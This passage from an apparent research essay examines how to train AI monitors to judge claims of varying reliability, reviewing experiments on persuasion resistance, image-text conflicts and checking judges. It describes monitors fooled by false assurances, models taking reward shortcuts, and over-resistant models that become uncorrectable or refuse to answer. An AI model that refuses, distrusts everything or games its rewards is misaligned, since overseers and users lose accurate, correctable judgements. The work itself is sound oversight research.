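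Finally, the tester should set some items aside and use them once, after choosing the prompts and training methods, to check whether improvements carry over to new cases. The rewording that seemed to fix the problem in Liu and Gao's models helped much less on new functions. As well as new pages, the reserved set should contain writers, phrasings and flaws that appear nowhere else, because a monitor may have learned the style of particular writers or one type of flaw. Both versions of a page should stay in the same set.

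### Training on false claims alone

If every claim in a training set is false, a monitor can get every item right by ignoring the claims or believing the opposite, and it is never penalised for doubting a true claim.

In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two small models debate trivia questions, with several alternative replies at each turn. A reply scored a point for a correct answer, plus the points of all the replies that followed from it. They used the scores to pair better replies with worse ones for preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better reply. One version of the training used only examples of resisting a wrong argument, another used only examples of accepting a right one, and a third used equal numbers of both.

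The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B. In half the test, the model had given a right answer and the other speaker argued for a wrong one. In the other half, the roles were reversed.

| Training | Keeps right answers | Accepts corrections | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

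Training this model only to resist made it nearly impossible to correct and didn't help it keep its right answers. The results varied a lot between runs, and in a related test some runs produced a model that refused to answer.

The balanced result is encouraging, but the model didn't learn to check anything. For the smaller 8B version, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict about 96% of its decisions to switch answers or keep its own from just the probabilities it gave to the two answers. The other speaker's apparent confidence made no significant difference. Comparing a claim with memory works for trivia, but a monitor that did this with a new software version would repeat the mistake of the reviewer that insisted "Claude 4" didn't exist.

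Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, extended the comparison to questions about safety. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on half of 2,246 multiple-choice questions and tested it on the rest, with three rounds of argument per question. The last column is a rough calculation of discriminability from their figures, counting an accepted correction as a hit and an accepted wrong argument as a false alarm.

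| Questions | Training | Accepts wrong arguments | Accepts corrections | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | None | 96.7% | 98.7% | 0.41 |
| Knowledge | Resist only | 6.6% | 14.4% | 0.44 |
| Knowledge | Balanced | 73.5% | 89.4% | 0.62 |
| Safety | None | 94.2% | 71.7% | −1.00 |
| Safety | Resist only | 0.7% | 1.2% | 0.22 |
| Safety | Balanced | 14.0% | 70.3% | 1.61 |

On the knowledge questions, training the model only to resist arguments cut its acceptance of wrong ones by 90 percentage points but left d′ almost unchanged, because the model had become less willing to accept any argument, right or wrong. Balanced training improved its judgement a lot on safety but only slightly on knowledge, where it still accepted nearly three quarters of the wrong arguments. The d′ values are rough because the two percentages used to calculate them come from different questions, those the model first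 answered correctly and those it got wrong.

Balanced examples don't always solve the problem. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models with two kinds of reply. One disagreed with a right answer without giving a reason, and the other responded to a wrong answer with a reference note supporting the right one. They then trained the models to resist the first kind, to use the second, or to do both.

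After training only to resist, Llama 3.1 8B gave in 33 points less often on a fact-checking dataset, but it also corrected its mistakes 49 to 54 points less often when it received good evidence. Training models both to resist and to correct their mistakes failed to improve both behaviours in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Qwen3-8B, which rarely gave in before training, gave in more often on all four datasets after training to resist.

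Ma and colleagues also found that many of the same components inside the models drive both behaviours, which may be why suppressing one often damages the other. A model could still, in principle, learn to distinguish the bare disagreement in their tests from a reference note, because the disagreement contains no evidence. A monitor has a harder task, because a false assurance and a true one can have exactly the same wording.

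Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the outcomes of its own attempts, can make blanket distrust hard to undo. If a model rejects every claim, training has no correct acceptances to reward. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites an experiment in which training against sycophancy rewarded correct true-or-false verdicts, and the share of true statements that the model called false rose from 38.5% to 51.5%. Some researchers add a penalty for false rejections to keep models from rejecting everything.

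### Training on sources that disagree

Other experiments train models on conflicting images and text, which is closer to a monitor's work. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 1,000 examples, divided equally among questions with no image, questions with only an image, and questions with an image and true, false or irrelevant text. The models learned to give the correct answer in each case. The table shows their percentage accuracy on everyday photographs before and after fine-tuning.

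| Test condition | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Image alone | 79.5 → 77.5 | 85.5 → 84.2 |
| True text added | 92.3 → 87.6 | 92.8 → 87.0 |
| False text added | 28.7 → 71.3 | 50.8 → 82.7 |
| Irrelevant text added | 79.4 → 77.3 | 83.7 → 84.0 |

This is a large gain in resistance from very little data, but the models also benefited less from true text after training. True text raised Qwen2-VL's accuracy over the image alone by 7.3 points before training and by 2.8 points afterwards. Deng and colleagues found that the questions with no image were important, because without them a model may reject text indiscriminately.

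The benefit carried over to naming the brand of a web page, where LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy, averaged over the three kinds of text, rose from 46% to 72%, but it hardly changed on maths problems (41.0% to 41.6%). However, whenever the text and the image disagreed in training, the image was right, so a model could succeed by always preferring the image. A monitor trained this way might reject a good stock record in favour of a blurred photograph.

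A similar imbalance may explain a less successful experiment. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, gave models two conflicting passages, one as text and the other as a picture of text. Qwen2.5-VL-7B tended to follow whichever came second. They measured its preference as

G = 100 × (I − T) / (I + T)

where I and T are the rates at which it followed the image and the text. A value of 100 means that it only ever followed the image, and −100 only the text.

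They then used preference training in which the picture was always the misleading input. When the picture came second, G fell slightly, from 68 to 66. When it came first, G fell from −69 to −88, so the existing preference for text became stronger. The training seems to have taught the model to distrust pictures in general, which helped a little when the picture came second and did harm when it came first.

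Supervised fine-tuning, which shows the model correct answers instead of pairs, did better. It reduced G from 74 to 52 in one order and moved it from −69 to −67 in the other. Telling models to consider both sources was unreliable. In one order, it moved GPT-5.4 from 2, which is near balance, to 71, a strong preference for the picture. Both passages were false in this test, so an even balance between them wouldn't have been good judgement either. But the experiment shows that a company should test its monitor with the claim both before and after the evidence.

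### Teaching a model to follow the chosen source

A developer can teach a model to follow whichever source the user names, instead of giving it a fixed preference. *Grounding on Request* describes training on pairs of examples that differ by one edit. Suppose a photograph shows scaffolding with a guard rail, but the caption says the rail is missing. If the user asks the model to go by the image, it should say that the rail is fitted. Editing the rail out of the photograph should change that answer, but editing only the caption should not.

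Let m(y | C) be the log-probability that the model gives to answer y in context C. The edit turns C into C′ and the right answer from v into v′. The training measures two changes:

Δ_old = m(v | C) − m(v | C′)

Δ_new = m(v′ | C′) − m(v′ | C)

The first is positive if the edit makes the old answer less likely, and the second if it makes the new answer more likely. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

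L = −log σ(γΔ_old) − log σ(γΔ_new)

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and γ is a positive constant that sets the scale. The developers add this to the ordinary loss for giving correct answers. Both changes can be positive without the final answer changing, since the old answer may still be the likelier one, so the test has to look at the answers themselves.

The table shows results for requests to follow the image, averaged over three small models and four sets of questions. The last two columns count only items that the model answered correctly both before and after the edit. One method trains a single new word that means "use the image", and another trains a larger set of added weights.

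| Method | Correct answer | Follows edit to image | Ignores edit to text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction | 55.5% | 36.7% | 45.5% |
| One learned word | 80.0% | 66.4% | 73.3% |
| Added weights | 91.1% | 80.0% | 86.9% |
| Added weights, new values | 83.3% | 70.6% | 78.3% |

With an ordinary instruction, about a third of the correct answers did not update to match the image when it changed. Training helped a great deal, though the added weights worked less well on colours, objects and other values that hadn't appeared in training. Training on the same edited examples separately, rather than in linked pairs, gave the models better control over text but not over images.

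Even the trained models often failed to follow a change in the picture when tested on frames from news videos. For one model with the added weights, cropping each frame to the relevant area raised the success rate from 38% to 60%. A monitor trained to trust a photograph over a written claim must therefore also be able to find the relevant detail in it, such as a guard rail.

Pan and colleagues got similar control without any training. They used ten examples to find 30 attention heads that strongly affected whether Qwen3-VL-8B followed the image or the text. On one set of conflicts, strengthening those heads' attention to the image raised the share of answers that matched the image from 47% to 80%, while telling the model to follow the image raised that share only to 61%. Strengthening the heads' attention to the text raised the share of answers that matched the text from 42% to 87%.

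Removing the text would have done slightly better in those conflicts, since the model got 85% right from the image alone. But it got 94.5% right when an accurate text came with the image, and removing all text would lose that gain. Pan and colleagues therefore tried a version that compares the model's answers from each source alone and intervenes more strongly when they differ. It kept most of the gain when the sources agreed, and the model still favoured the chosen source when they conflicted.

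With either method, someone outside the model has to choose which source to trust. That is practical when the same source should be trusted for a whole class of questions. A pharmacy could tell its monitor to trust the label about a pill's dose and the photograph about whether the seal is broken. Such a rule doesn't help when two programmers of different reliability write the same comment.

### Why rewarding correct verdicts isn't enough

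Reinforcement learning could in principle teach a monitor to make that choice, since weighing claims well would earn it more reward. But checking may add very little reward. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one earns nothing, and the monitor would otherwise believe the claim. If 2% of the claims in training are false and a check catches 90% of them, checking earns an extra 0.018 points on average. If training deducts 0.02 points for the additional steps, the monitor does better by believing every claim. If 30% of the claims are false, checking earns an extra 0.27 points, far more than the deduction. But the monitor may then learn that 30% of claims are false, and doubt far too many of them in deployment when it can't check.

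Rewarding correct verdicts also doesn't distinguish verdicts based on evidence from those based on a shortcut. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) studies models that search for evidence, with a reliability label on each source. By its standard, a label should affect how confident a model is and how much it searches, but changing the label alone shouldn't reverse the verdict. Reinforcement learning made Qwen3-8B's verdicts reverse 44% more often when only the labels changed, but its accuracy moved by less than two points, so a company tracking only accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

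That standard is too strict for a monitor with weak evidence, because whether it should believe a claim it can't check may depend on who wrote the claim. The standard makes more sense for claims the monitor can check.

Rewarding the monitor for every check would be crude, because it could collect the reward by running pointless checks. *VeriCUA* (2026) trained a judge of computer-using agents to use its checks better. The judge can send a probe to inspect the environment before it decides whether an agent succeeded. The researchers compared the trained judge with one that was only prompted, using each to supply the rewards for training an agent.

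| Measure | Prompted judge | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a probe | 5.7% | 4.3% |
| Probe requests that fail | 16.6% | 3.2% |
| False-negative rate | 10.0% | 4.6% |
| Agrees with a program that tests the result | 77.8% | 81.4% |

The trained judge probed less often, but far more of its requests worked. It also wrongly failed fewer successful agents, so fewer good runs went unrewarded. The comparison rests on one training run with each judge, and the gain in agreement is modest. Still, it is direct evidence that developers can train a judge to check more effectively without checking more often.

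### A training set with writers of varying reliability

None of the language-model experiments above trained a monitor on writers with different track records, which calibrated scepticism seems to require. A proposal for such a training set follows.

Each batch would introduce several invented writers. One writer's claims might be right 50% of the time, another's 80% and another's 99%, and the monitor would see the results of earlier checks on each writer's claims. The names would change between batches so that the monitor couldn't memorise them. Some writers would be reliable about one subject and not another, like a programmer who knows what the shop wants but underestimates security risks. Each would write both reassurances and warnings.

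The quality of the evidence would vary independently of the writer's reliability. Otherwise the monitor might learn that a blurred photograph usually comes with an honest note. The monitor could check some claims by using a stated amount of resources. For others, it would have to rely on the writer's record or escalate. The reward would account for the harm each error causes and the resources each check uses. It would explicitly penalise flagging sound work and give no bonus for the number of checks.

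The share of false claims would also vary between batches, and the records would reflect it. The developer could then include enough false claims to make checking worthwhile without teaching the monitor that a fixed proportion of claims is false. After training, the developer would set the flagging threshold using the fault rates in the company's real work.

Pairs of examples that differ in only one respect could teach the monitor what should change its verdict. In one kind of pair, only the code would differ, and the verdict should depend on what the code does. In the other, only the writer of the claim would differ. The verdict should then stay the same if the monitor can check the claim, but should sometimes change if it can't. *Grounding on Request* used pairs like the first kind, with images and captions in place of code and claims. The second kind is untested.

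The closest evidence that a system can learn how a source's reliability varies comes from research outside language models. Tenali, Sidheekh and colleagues (2026) built a classifier that combines several sources and adjusts how much it relies on each one for each item (*Context-specific Credibility-aware Multimodal Fusion with Conditional Probabilistic Circuits*). They trained it on data in which particular sources became unreliable for particular classes of item. In heavy noise, it was up to 29% more accurate than systems that gave each source a fixed reliability.

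They measure a source's credibility for an item as

credibility of i = D_KL(P(Y | x, z) ‖ P(Y | x without i, z))

Here Y is the answer, x is all the sources, z is what the system has inferred about the conditions, and D_KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The formula measures how much leaving out source i changes the system's answer, so a confident lie that the system believed would also score highly. Noise leaves traces in an image or a recording that a system can learn to detect, but a false comment may leave none, so a monitor would depend much more on the writer's track record and its own checks.

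A developer could test whether a monitor has learned to use those records by training a second copy on the same items with the records shuffled among the writers. On held-out items with accurate records, the original should do better than the second copy on claims that neither can check. If the two do equally well, the original has probably learned something else, such as a general level of suspicion.
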